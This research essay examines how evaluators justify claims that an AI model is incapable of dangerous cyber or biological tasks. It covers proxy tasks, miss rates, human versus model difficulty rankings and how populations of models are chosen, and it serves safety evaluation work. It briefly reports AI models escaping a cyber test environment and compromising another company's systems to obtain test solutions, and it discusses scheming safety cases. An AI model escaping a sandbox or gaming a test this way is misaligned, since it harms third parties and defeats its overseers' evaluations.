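# Calibrating Dangerous Capability Proxies on Populations of AI Models

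## What an inability claim assumes about its proxy tasks

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or assisting with a biological weapon. If the model does badly on the tests, the developer may argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. It is one kind of safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Other safety cases rest on restrictions around the model or on evidence that it behaves well. Developers relied mainly on inability arguments in 2024 (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, 2024), and they still use them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that two of the company's models could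 find security flaws and write pieces of the code that would exploit them, but in testing neither could carry out an autonomous, end-to-end attack on a hardened target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model below the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

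Evaluators may want to know whether a model could break into a company's well-defended network without human help. The break-in is the *target step*, the harmful action whose feasibility for the model is in question. Evaluators give the model a *proxy task* that is safer than letting it attack a real company and is easy to grade. For example, the model must name the file that contains the one security flaw planted in a small program. If it cannot find the file, the evaluators conclude that it could not break into the network either, and this conclusion is the *inability claim*.

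Evaluators have good reasons to stop at the proxy. Clymer and colleagues note that directly testing whether a system can develop a bioweapon would be dangerous. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, cite cost as well as ethics. They write that nobody can check whether an amateur with an AI model could build such a weapon, but evaluators can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the process. Network attacks seem easier to stage because evaluators can build an isolated practice network, but the isolation can fail. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a cyber evaluation in which OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and compromised the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the test solutions.

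### The inference in steps

Written out, the reasoning is short:

1. The model fails the proxy task.
2. The proxy task is easier for models than the target step.
3. Therefore the model would fail at the target step.

Step 1 takes more work than it seems to, because evaluators only observe failed attempts under one set-up, and a better set-up may turn failure into success. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a case where GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a security benchmark. With new scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work), the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. They conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

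A model that can do a task may also fail every trial by chance. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat "the model cannot do this" as the statistical hypothesis that the model's true success rate is below some threshold. If the threshold is 1%, an evaluator needs 299 independent attempts with no successes to reject a true rate of 1% or higher at the usual 5% level. They found that several widely cited negative findings rest on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

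More attempts and better tools can strengthen step 1, but not step 2, the *ordering assumption*. Even a thousand failures on the proxy provide no evidence about which of the two tasks is harder.

The ordering assumption usually seems plausible because people picture the target step as a series of tasks that must all be completed. To break into a network, for example, an attacker has to find a flaw, work out how to use it, and then get from the first machine to the ones that matter. The chance of completing every task cannot exceed the chance of completing any one of them. So if the proxy is one of these tasks, then P(target) ≤ P(proxy), and the ordering holds.

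The inequality holds only if the proxy tests the same link under the same conditions. A real intruder can look over thousands of machines, pick the weakest and keep trying for weeks, while the proxy may give the model one program and one hour. The evaluators have then tested a harder version of the link than the one in the chain, so a model could fail the proxy and still complete the break-in.

### Necessity, difficulty and correlation

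People usually defend a proxy task by claiming that the target step requires it, that it is easier than the target step, or that scores on it track the real capability. These claims sound similar but have very different consequences.

A proxy is *necessary* if no system can carry out the target step without also being able to do the proxy. Failure on a necessary proxy therefore rules out the target step, and this requires no further assumptions.

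If the proxy is *easier on average*, more models pass it than can carry out the target step, but a particular model may still fail the proxy and be able to carry out the step. Similarly, more people can ride a bicycle than can swim a kilometre, but some swimmers never learned to ride. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that models can differ systematically in which test questions favour them, even after accounting for overall ability. A question that is easy for most models can therefore be hard for the one under test.

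If the two *correlate*, models that do better on the proxy tend to do better at the target step, but there can be many exceptions. Either task could still be the harder one.

Suppose 40 models in a population of 100 can carry out the target step, and evaluators have two candidate proxies.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the target step, pass the proxy | 34 | 40 |
| Can do the target step, fail the proxy | 6 | 0 |
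| Cannot do the target step, pass the proxy | 16 | 55 |
| Cannot do the target step, fail the proxy | 44 | 5 |
| Correlation between proxy and target step | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Proxy A is easier than the target step on average, since 50 models pass it and 40 manage the target step, and the correlation between the two is fairly strong. Yet six dangerous models fail Proxy A, and an evaluator who trusted it would declare all six harmless. Proxy B hardly correlates with the target step, because almost every model passes it. But every capable model passes it, so in this population failing B is conclusive evidence that a model can't do the target step. B's practical drawback is that it clears only five of the 60 incapable models.

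Correlation is still a common test of a proxy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI adds to people's capacity for harm, suggests that a proxy should predict performance on similar tasks with, for example, an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 before researchers extend its findings to dissimilar ones. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for.) In the invented population, Proxy A has an R² of about 0.33. Such a threshold is sensible for estimating how much help a model gives, but unsuitable for ruling out a capability.

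An inability claim also assumes that any system that could reach the goal would have passed the proxy test. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a proxy test as *sound* for a goal when the reverse holds, meaning that every output that passes the test also meets the goal. Customers want soundness from a test of useful work, but it doesn't support an inability claim. If a test is sound, a system is at least as likely to meet the goal as to pass the test, so failing the test doesn't show that the system can't meet the goal.

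The inference is certain if passing the proxy is strictly necessary for carrying out the target step. If models that can carry out the target step almost never fail the proxy, the inference is only probable. For step 3 to follow, the ordering assumption must mean at least this weaker condition, applied model by model. It isn't enough for the proxy to be easier than the target step on average.

### What three papers from 2024 require

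Clymer and colleagues build the implication into their definition. In their standard argument, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists strategies for causing harm, then designs proxy tasks "intended to be such that" a system unable to do them is unable to execute those strategies. In one of their examples, AI systems steal another model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by getting unauthorised access to a laboratory's servers. The proxy task is to identify weaknesses in login checks from a list of relevant information. They also ask developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model manages only the easy ones, the margin is the remaining distance in difficulty. This helps with surprises such as better scaffolding, but it still relies on the ordering assumption, since a margin means little unless the tasks rise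 in difficulty for models.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out a cyber case in more detail. Its example threat is a model that raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure. The proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a system. The template defines proxy tasks as tasks on which performance "is correlated with" performance on the high-level capability, but it counts them as *adequate* only if a score below the threshold implies that the threat is of no concern. Adequacy therefore comes very close to requiring that the threat be impossible without a score at or above the threshold, and correlation alone is not enough to show this.

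The template offers two kinds of support. Experts estimate how well a given type of attacker would do on the puzzles. In human baseline experiments, people of known skill attempt the puzzles with only internet search, and their scores set the thresholds. Goemans and colleagues warn that study volunteers may lack real attackers' motivation and practical constraints.

These baselines are also difficult to use as support for the ordering because they tie scores to *people's* abilities. A person who cannot solve a beginner's puzzle is unlikely to carry out an intrusion, because people mostly learn to solve such puzzles first. Models need not acquire skills in that order, and human judgements of difficulty can mislead evaluators who apply them to models. Goemans and colleagues also concede that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does poorly. Choosing tasks this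 way directly undermines the ordering, because capable models are more likely to fail a task that was picked because the model under evaluation fails it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, give the strictest version of the requirement, that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. They ask developers to declare such assumptions openly and justify them to outside experts, but doubt that developers can do so today. They accept that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but argue that nobody can yet rigorously justify that ordering. Their companion paper adds that an early-warning skill and the dangerous one may appear together if a third factor produces both.

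Companies have often left the assumption unstated. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, choose tasks they believe to be "closely correlated with capabilities necessary" for severe harm, and count failure on those tasks as evidence that the model lacks the capability. It is fair to call this evidence, but correlation alone does not establish how strong it is. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* complained that OpenAI did not say how it thought results from its biological tests of o3 translate into real-world help for an attacker.

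### Routes that do not need the proxy skill

Barnett and Thiergart also raise the sharpest objection to the ordering assumption. If a model could cause the harm in an unanticipated way that does not require the skill the proxy tests, then failing the proxy is poor evidence of safety. In the network example, finding flaws in code is necessary only for the route the evaluators had in mind. A model that is hopeless at it might still talk an employee into handing over a password.

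Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to answer this objection when the danger is human misuse, provided the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. But Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to answer it for AI systems acting on their own, which may exploit openings "in inhuman ways".

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The company reasoned that such harm requires both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and proxy tasks suggested that the model fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) identifies severe harms that required no stealth. One was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty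 update disrupted 8.5 million Windows machines. Another was the Knight Capital incident of August 2012, when an erroneous software release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

Both were accidents, so they provide little evidence about how a model would do this on purpose, but they undermine the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment.

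### Measuring the order on many models

Experts argue that a proxy is necessary for the harder task by trying to think of every route to that task. An evaluator can also measure whether the proxy is easier, because many AI systems already exist and they differ widely in strength. If the proxy is easier in the sense that matters, hardly any models that can do the harder task should fail the proxy. Counting these failures will include any model that does the harder task by a strange route and fails the proxy, even if no one foresaw the route. The count can only detect routes that the tested models use, so it does not answer Barnett and Thiergart's objection for future models.

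The data form a *response matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per task, in which each cell holds a pass or a fail, or a success rate. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) uses the binary form, in which X_ij is 1 if model i answered question j correctly and 0 otherwise. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collects answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in all. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses the successes and failures of many models to estimate how hard each question is.

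For a proxy and a target step, the number to extract from the matrix is the *miss rate*:

miss rate = (models that can do the target step but fail the proxy) ÷ (all models that can do the target step)

A strictly necessary proxy has a miss rate of zero. In the invented population, Proxy A's miss rate is 6/40, or 15%, and Proxy B's is 0.

The miss rate is not yet the probability that a model which failed the proxy is dangerous. That also depends on how common the dangerous ability is. Write m for the miss rate, π for the share of models that can do the target step, and s for the share of incapable models that fail the proxy. Among the models that fail the proxy, the share that can nevertheless do the target step is

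mπ / (mπ + s(1 − π)).

For Proxy A this gives 6/50, or 12%. If models improve until 80% of them can do the target step, while m and s stay the same, the figure rises to 45%. Failing the same proxy is then much less reassuring. A low miss rate matters most for the newest models, where π is uncertain and probably rising. A developer who reports only that a model failed the proxy has left out both the miss rate and π.

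The formula is hard to apply to a real hazard because its denominator counts models that can do the target step, and for the reasons above evaluators have seldom let any model try. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* discarded questions on which all models got the same result, because such questions carry no information about differences between the models. A target step that nobody has run, or that every model has failed, is no more useful for calibration. The miss rate then has to come from a *stand-in task* that evaluators can safely run and that resembles the target step closely enough for some models to pass it and others to fail.

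## Where human estimates of difficulty help and where they mislead

Evaluators have to pick a proxy and a stand-in task before any model has tried either, so they begin by guessing how hard each candidate is. They usually base the guess on expert ratings or on how long a skilled person takes to do the task. If the same tasks were hard for people and for models, the guess would also settle the ordering assumption. In practice, the order of difficulty for people matches the order for models fairly well when tasks are far apart in difficulty, and much less well when they are close together.

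### Human completion time

The best evidence for trusting human estimates concerns how long tasks take people. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of difficulty on 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The tasks range from single-step computer operations to software engineering and AI research problems. The first measure is the time needed by a person who knows the field but has not seen the task. The second is calculated only from the results of AI systems, with a system passing a task if it succeeded in at least half of its trials. Liu and colleagues combined these results with those from four other benchmarks in a response matrix, with 51% of the cells filled. They then fitted an item response model, which places the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models on one scale.

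Difficulty for models closely tracks the logarithm of human time, rising linearly with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so going from one minute to ten minutes adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to ten hours.

Liu and colleagues had a reason to expect a straight line. If capability grows exponentially, a model's ability on this logarithmic scale rises steadily from year to year. METR had found that the length of task the best models can do also grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises steadily too, and plotting one against the other gives a straight line. But this argument is about the progress of the best models over time, so it gives no reason to expect any particular task to lie near the line.

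The line did less well on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, where Liu and colleagues used it to predict human times from model results. The R² was only 0.45, though 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and double the actual time. Even errors within that range can put two tasks in the wrong order if one takes less than four times as long as the other.

The line also covers a limited range of models and tasks. Only 14 of the systems that Liu and colleagues list had results on the METR tasks, and the newest of those was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Liu and colleagues also left out the Cybench exercises that no model solved, because model results give no reliable estimate of how hard those exercises are. For the same reason, nobody can check whether a target step that every current model fails lies near the line.

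### Rankings within a single test

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* gives a much less favourable picture. It estimates difficulty for models from public results on six question sets, with more than 4,000 models for each. It then compares these estimates with measures of difficulty for people, such as the length of the question or answer, the number of reasoning steps, and the school grade. It uses Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order and is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

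| Question set | Human-based measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | Answer length | −0.28 |

The first two rows show the highest correlations in the comparison. The number of reasoning steps is a useful guide to difficulty on one set of mathematics problems but useless on the other, so an evaluator can't assume that a measure that works on one test will work on another.

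Not all of this is evidence against human judgement, because answer length isn't a person's estimate of how hard a question is. ARC, a set of school science questions, offers a better test because experts rated its questions as easy, medium or hard. Those ratings also correlated only weakly with difficulty for models.

How can this be squared with the 0.9 in *BRIDGE*? Part of the answer is the range of the tasks. METR's tasks differ enormously in length, while the questions in one test are all fairly similar, and any correlation shrinks when the range narrows. Write r for the correlation over the full range and u for the spread of the narrower set as a fraction of the full spread. If the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation in the narrower set is

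ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.9 and u = 1/4, this gives 0.46. So the same relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models could produce a correlation of 0.9 on METR's tasks and less than 0.5 within one test. It could not produce a negative correlation, so the measures that correlate negatively do fail. This is a problem for calibration because evaluators usually want proxies close to the target step, where human rankings are weakest.

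Difficulty estimates based on models predicted how new models would perform much better than human estimates did. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* sorted each question set into ten groups by model-estimated difficulty, then tested Qwen3 models that had not been used to make the estimates. The Qwen3 models' accuracy fell consistently from the easier groups to the harder ones.

### Tasks on which people and models disagree

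The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its cyber tasks by the time an expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. AISI's longest tasks show that expert time can be a poor guide to what a strong model finds difficult. Six of them should take an expert more than eight hours, and the longest should take 12. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process.

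The estimates of how many hours tasks take people are also uncertain. AISI has timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' guesses for the rest. Even the six longest tasks have few timed attempts. An evaluator who orders tasks by these figures may misjudge which are harder for people, regardless of whether the same order holds for models.

Specialists can also misjudge how long a test will stay out of reach. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved its hardest practice network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". This mistake was about the pace of progress, not which of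 two tasks is harder, but a developer makes the same kind of guess when it relies on experts to estimate how far a model is from a dangerous ability.

Underestimating a proxy's difficulty is more dangerous for an inability claim, because a proxy that looks easy to people may be hard for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

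The same five models reached 100% when one success in four tries counted as a pass, so they had the ability but used it unreliably. If a proxy requires success on every try, evaluators will record failures on tasks that the model can do. When failures are meant to show that a model can't do a task, one success in several tries should count as a pass.

Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Suppose a proxy asks a model to read a setting off a photograph of a machine and then work out what is wrong with the machine. A model that misreads the photograph fails, even if it could diagnose the fault from a written description. If the target step involves only text, that failure is irrelevant to whether the model can do the step.

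Evaluators can't use the benchmark to estimate how often models fail easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Still, 321 starting questions met all the criteria, so people who look for easy tasks that models fail can find plenty of them.

Models also differ in which tasks are hardest for them, so no single human ranking of difficulty could match all of them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 software engineering tasks, with five runs per task for each model. The task scores of the top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42. Their scores differed by 40 percentage points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. With only five runs per task, some of these gaps are probably due to chance. But if even part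 of the difference is real, the order of difficulty for some pairs of tasks is reversed between the two models.

### How one pair can be wrong when the average is right

A correlation summarises all the tasks, but an inability claim usually depends on two. Here are ten invented tasks, tried by 50 invented models.

| Task | Human time | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | 48 |
| B | 4 minutes | 45 |
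| C | 10 minutes | 41 |
| D | 30 minutes | 36 |
| **E (proxy)** | **1 hour** | **15** |
| F | 2 hours | 27 |
| G | 4 hours | 21 |
| **H (stand-in task)** | **8 hours** | **31** |
| I | 16 hours | 9 |
| J | 40 hours | 3 |

Human time and difficulty for models have a Spearman correlation of 0.89 here, and human time puts 40 of the 45 pairs in the right order. But E and H are one of the five pairs it gets wrong. E takes a person an eighth as long as H, yet only 15 models pass E, while 31 pass H. If an evaluator uses E as the proxy for H, at least 16 of the 31 models that pass H will fail the proxy, a miss rate of at least 52%.

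When one task takes people longer than another, the chance that it is easier for models depends on the correlation between human time and difficulty for models, and on how far apart the two tasks are in human time. The next table gives this chance, assuming that difficulty for models and the logarithm of human time are jointly normal, and that one standard deviation of human time is a tenfold difference.

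| Difference in human time | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 24% | 42% |
| 10 times | 7% | 34% |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 21% |
| Two tasks picked at random | 14% | 33% |

If human time and difficulty for models have a correlation of 0.9, a hundredfold difference in human time is strong evidence about which of two tasks is harder for models, but a threefold difference is weak evidence. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundredfold difference leaves a one-in-five chance of getting the order wrong. The lowest error estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes a normal distribution, and a single unusual requirement, such as reading a picture, can make a task's difficulty for models very different from what human time predicts.

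These chances also apply only to pairs chosen without looking at the results. Suppose evaluators draw up 100 proxies that experts consider much easier than the target step, and the experts are right about 95 of them. A model that can do the target step passes those 95 and fails the other five. If the evaluators then search the results for a failed task and base the inability claim on it, they are certain to pick one of the five and reach a false conclusion, even though the experts were right about 95% of the proxies.

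Human estimates of difficulty become more misleading as models improve. A weak model fails many tasks, most of them because they are too hard for it. A strong model passes nearly everything that people find easy, so the few easy-looking tasks it still fails are more likely to be exceptions.

### When the order must be measured

Human estimates of difficulty are good enough for deciding which tasks to run. If experts misjudge a task's difficulty at this stage, the model results will show the mistake, and the evaluators will have wasted only some computing time. The time people take to complete a task is a better first estimate of its difficulty than an expert's rating, and a rating is better than the length of the question.

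Sometimes the order of difficulty follows from how the tasks are defined, without measurement. Liu and colleagues split each machine learning competition in one of their benchmarks into tasks, including submitting a valid entry and winning a medal. No system can win a medal without a valid entry, so under equal conditions the order holds for every model, including future ones.

In most other cases, the order of difficulty needs to be measured before a developer bases an inability claim on it. A very large difference in measured human completion times between tasks of the same kind is some reason to trust the order provisionally until the model results come in. The order deserves much less trust when the times are within a factor of ten of each other, when the tasks require different skills, or when the human times are guesses. If the evaluators chose the proxy after seeing the model fail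 it, expert opinion about its difficulty should carry almost no weight.

Measuring difficulty does not require running every model on every task. When Liu and colleagues deleted a random half of their results and estimated the difficulties again, the new ranking of tasks correlated with the original at more than 0.97.

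## Choosing the models and a measurable stand-in for the harmful step

The miss rate depends on which models evaluators include and which stand-in task they run. A poor choice of either can make a bad proxy look reliable, and later calculations cannot correct that error.

### What counts as one model

Each row of the response matrix has to specify a model's scaffolding, number of attempts and token budget as well as its name, because these can determine whether the model passes a task. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.) McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger token budgets than usual. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 on a set of software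 engineering tasks. On a test of expert knowledge, repeated submissions raised success by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, compared with 9.3 points without that feedback.

A small budget on the stand-in task makes the proxy look better than it is. Some models that could do the stand-in with a larger budget are counted as incapable, and if they also fail the proxy, the miss rate excludes those failures. Evaluators should therefore give models as generous a set-up as possible on the stand-in, and run the proxy exactly as they will for the inability claim. Even a generous budget may be too small. In McFadyen and colleagues' data on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

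Model names are also too vague because developers keep changing their models. AISI received two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's practice networks. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published before. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, sets a good example by treating each pairing of a model with an agent program as a separate system and recording the versions of both.

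Evaluators can enlarge the population by running one model with several scaffolds, but this adds less evidence than it seems to. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, modelled the chance that model m with scaffold s completes task j as

P = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β_j),

where θ_m and θ_s are the abilities of the model and the scaffold, β_j is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On one software benchmark, the formula predicted results for new combinations of familiar models and scaffolds with a score of 0.930, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model fitted to all the results, including those ones, scored 0.949. Under this formula a better scaffold makes every task easier and never changes which of two tasks is harder. Ten scaffolds around one model therefore provide ten levels of ability but little new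 evidence about order. Ge and colleagues caution that the formula may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

### The range of abilities

If a model passes both the proxy and the stand-in, or fails both, its results don't reveal which task is harder. Only models between these extremes can pass one task and fail the other. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how informative a model is by 4p(1 − p), where p is its average success rate. This equals 1 for a model that solves half the tasks and 0 for a model that solves all or none. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) similarly notes that if a model gets nearly every exam question right, its answers may not vary enough to separate the easy questions from the hard ones.

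The population still needs both very strong and very weak models. If even the strongest models fail the stand-in, the task may be impossible as set, and any of the weakest models that pass the proxy may be guessing or using a shortcut.

Including too many very strong models can make a bad proxy look reliable. Suppose 40 models can do the stand-in. Thirty are far more capable than the stand-in requires, and all of them pass the proxy. The other ten can only just do the stand-in, and four of them fail the proxy. The overall miss rate is 10%, but among the barely capable models it is 40%. The higher figure matters more for an inability claim, because a model that fails the proxy is unlikely to be far above the level the target step requires. Evaluators should report the miss rate for barely capable models separately.

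### Helpful-only versions, checkpoints and open-weight models

Developers train released models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal can look like a failure in the response matrix. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A matrix built from released versions could therefore make GPT-6 Astra look weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it is the stronger model.

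For this reason, evaluators prefer *helpful-only* versions, which have no safeguards and no training to avoid harm. Anthropic (2026) tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, along with snapshots that had full safety training. Switching off a developer's external filters does not make a model helpful-only. AISI switched off these filters when it ran seven models on two practice networks, but Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the models "were not helpful-only variants".

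Checkpoints from a single training run show ability growing in small steps, so evaluators can see whether a model learned the proxy before the stand-in. But the checkpoints cover only one path of development, and usually only the developer has them.

Open-weight models are easier to obtain because anyone can download their parameters. Evaluators with the parameters can often undo refusal training, and the model stays available in the same form. Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on a practice network at about $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

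The best open-weight models in AISI's comparison trailed the closed ones by four to seven months, so a population of open-weight models may include none that can complete a hard stand-in task. Open-weight models also seem to have a different balance of skills from closed ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on 70 short cyber tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model, on a long simulated attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. AISI treats the results on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

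If the pattern is real, calibrating only on open-weight models would favour short proxies, because a model that is relatively good at short tasks will rarely fail a short proxy and still complete a long attack. A closed model that is relatively good at long tasks might fail the proxy but complete the attack.

### How many models are enough

Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how many models an evaluator needs. They divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. The 12 models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They then estimated the difficulty of every question on 21 benchmarks and repeated the estimates with each model left out in turn. On every benchmark, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.97 or more on average. The lowest individual correlation was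 0.91.

A dozen models with well-spread abilities can be enough to rank a large set of questions. The check is fairly easy to pass, since the two sets of estimates always share 11 models, and it tests the ranking as a whole, not single pairs of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average correlation was 0.99. Yet when Sun and colleagues compared pairs of questions one model at a time, the model did worse on the easier question in 25% of cases. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because each model tried each question only four times and many pairs were close in difficulty, but a stable ranking can still have many exceptions.

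Agent benchmarks are closer to most dangerous tasks, but for these Sun and colleagues used existing results from 15 to 66 closed models and did not run the leave-one-out check. They also tried to fit models with two or three separate abilities, but most of these fits did not converge. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that 395 models were too few for an earlier method that estimated up to 15 abilities. The difficulty of estimating separate abilities seriously limits calibration, because differences between skills are one reason that two tasks can swap order of difficulty from one model to another.

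Evaluators who need a miss rate should count only the models that can do the stand-in. A well-spread population of a dozen models may include only two or three that can.

### Near-copies

Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are slight variations on one another. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) found only 869 distinct checkpoints among 1,000 leaderboard entries, and these came from 50 combinations of model family and size. They judged this harmless for estimating question difficulty. Estimates from two random halves of 500 models each correlated at 0.992, although relatives of the same models probably appeared in both halves. But they warn that the duplication inflates any figure that counts models. The miss rate is such a figure, and six versions of one model that can all do the stand-in and all pass the proxy amount to little more than one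 observation.

Related models tend to fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models that share a developer or a base architecture. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), the results of 17 models that process images and text correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. The paper concludes that the 17 models are worth fewer than three independent voters. That figure is too low for calibration, because models' results also correlate when some questions are harder for all models, and evaluators want to measure that shared difficulty.

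The evidence is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on estimation questions and found that related models did not clearly share more errors than unrelated ones, because all of them tended to make the same errors. Choosing models from different developers may therefore not remove shared blind spots. Adding a model from a new family is still better than adding another version of one already in the population, and any related models that remain need less statistical weight.

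### Three kinds of stand-in task

As the stand-in, evaluators can use a benign task with the same structure as the target step, a harmful step that models have only recently become able to do, or a simulated environment.

| Stand-in task | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign task with the same structure | The sequence of steps and the kind of reasoning | Opponents, secrecy and specialised dangerous knowledge |
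| Step that was formerly out of reach | A real part of a harmful act, at its real difficulty | Whatever still stops today's models |
| Simulated environment | A long chain of steps, tool use and recovery from mistakes | Active defenders and the cost of detection |

A benign task is the safest choice and often the only one in biology. In one example, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* replaces planning how to acquire materials with dangerous uses with planning how to make a harmless protein. It warns that results on benign tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones. People with harmful aims have to hide their methods and exploit weaknesses in systems, while a benign task usually has clear criteria for success. Models may also have been trained on many more published instructions for the benign task than for the target step, which would make the benign task easier for them.

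If evaluators choose a step that older models could not do but newer ones can, they can check old claims of inability against what happened later. They run the proxy on models from both groups. If models that can do the step still fail the proxy, the proxy would have supported a false claim of inability.

OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical threshold for cyber ability but could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on challenges labelled easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, so those cannot yet serve as stand-ins. Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, so evaluators shouldn't rely on the labels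 to rank them by difficulty.

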